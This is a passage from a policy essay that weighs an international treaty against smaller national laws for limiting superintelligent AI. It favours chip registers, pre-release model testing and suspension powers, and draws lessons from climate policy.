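This is a serious objection to relying on slow changes in public opinion or industry, but it does not favour going straight to a treaty. A treaty also needs willing governments and national legislation, and the American government is not willing. *If Anyone Builds It* is right that a small step would be inadequate on a short timetable, but so would a full ban that nobody will sign.

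The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, so a law that slowed it that much would change the forecast dates. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) concludes that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". For a legislature with little time, this is an argument for measures that work on the day they take effect.

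### Which small laws look most useful

The evidence favours laws that give a government information and the power to act on it. A register of large chip clusters, inspectors who can test a model before release, and an official who can suspend a training run would all be useful under either forecast, because they could help in an emergency next year and a treaty would need them later. They also address the lack of a capable regulator, which is the obstacle that early climate policy most plausibly removed and one that AI policy also faces. In this respect, the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model for 90 days is a better small step than another duty to publish a safety framework.

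A national ban on superintelligence itself is more useful in a country with leading developers, and it burdens that country less than a ban on computing or research would. But courts can hardly enforce it without some limits on precursors. A trigger clause is the best response to the objection that such limits would make developers relocate, although it delays when the limits take effect. The case for unilateral limits on data centres is the weakest, because they place a large burden on the country that adopts them and leave most routes to superintelligence open.

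Reporting laws are harder to judge. They give stricter laws something to build on, but they may also persuade the public that someone has dealt with the problem. The carbon tax experiments suggest that honest labelling reduces this risk, but the participants did not have to vote, campaign or run for office.

Climate policy is also a poor guide to the most important question, which is how much people must give up as limits tighten. Solar panels became cheaper, so each stricter target required people to give up less than they had feared. A stricter limit on AI would require them to give up more each year, because the systems they could otherwise have had would be more capable. Pahle and colleagues' sequence works by reducing the sacrifice the final step requires, and no AI law proposed so far would do that. Stronger evidence of danger could still make people more willing to accept the sacrifice.
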